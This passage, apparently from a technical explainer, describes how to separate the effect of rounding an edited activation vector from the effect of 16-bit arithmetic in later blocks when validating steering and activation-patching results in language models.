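- **C:** the rounded vector in the 16-bit model

The float32 runs should use the recorded 16-bit stream at all other positions, so that the later blocks start from the same values. They should also use the 16-bit weights converted to float32. The baseline to subtract from each run is one in which the same model receives the unedited h.

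The difference between A and B comes only from rounding the edited vector. The difference between B and C comes only from the arithmetic in later blocks. If the steering effect of 0.05 were in dispute, the results might look like this:

| A | B | C | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Rounding made no difference |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Storing the vector removed most of its effect |
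| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The rounding error in the vector caused most of the effect |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Later 16-bit arithmetic caused most of the effect |

Comparing only A and C could miss a problem, because the two errors can cancel. Repeating C at several batch sizes shows whether its difference from B is larger than the noise floor.

The comparison starts at the edited layer, so it leaves out rounding in earlier blocks and in the weights. Further runs can isolate these effects. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* isolates the effect of rounding the weights in Pythia-70M. The loss rises from 4.55 in float32 to 6.68 in bfloat16, but only to 4.56 with bfloat16 weights and float32 arithmetic, so nearly all the increase comes from the arithmetic.

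No published study appears to have rerun a patching result with all three versions. The closest is the Déjà View experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but it compares only A with C, so it can't separate the effect of rounding the perturbation from the effect of rounding in later steps.

Senthil Kumar's Qwen3 experiment would be a good first case, because its patches seemed to restore many failed answers when they should have done almost nothing. The copied vectors were already in bfloat16, so A and B would be the same run. If the restoration rate fell close to zero in that run and stayed high in C, the patches would have done little more than change how the model rounds.
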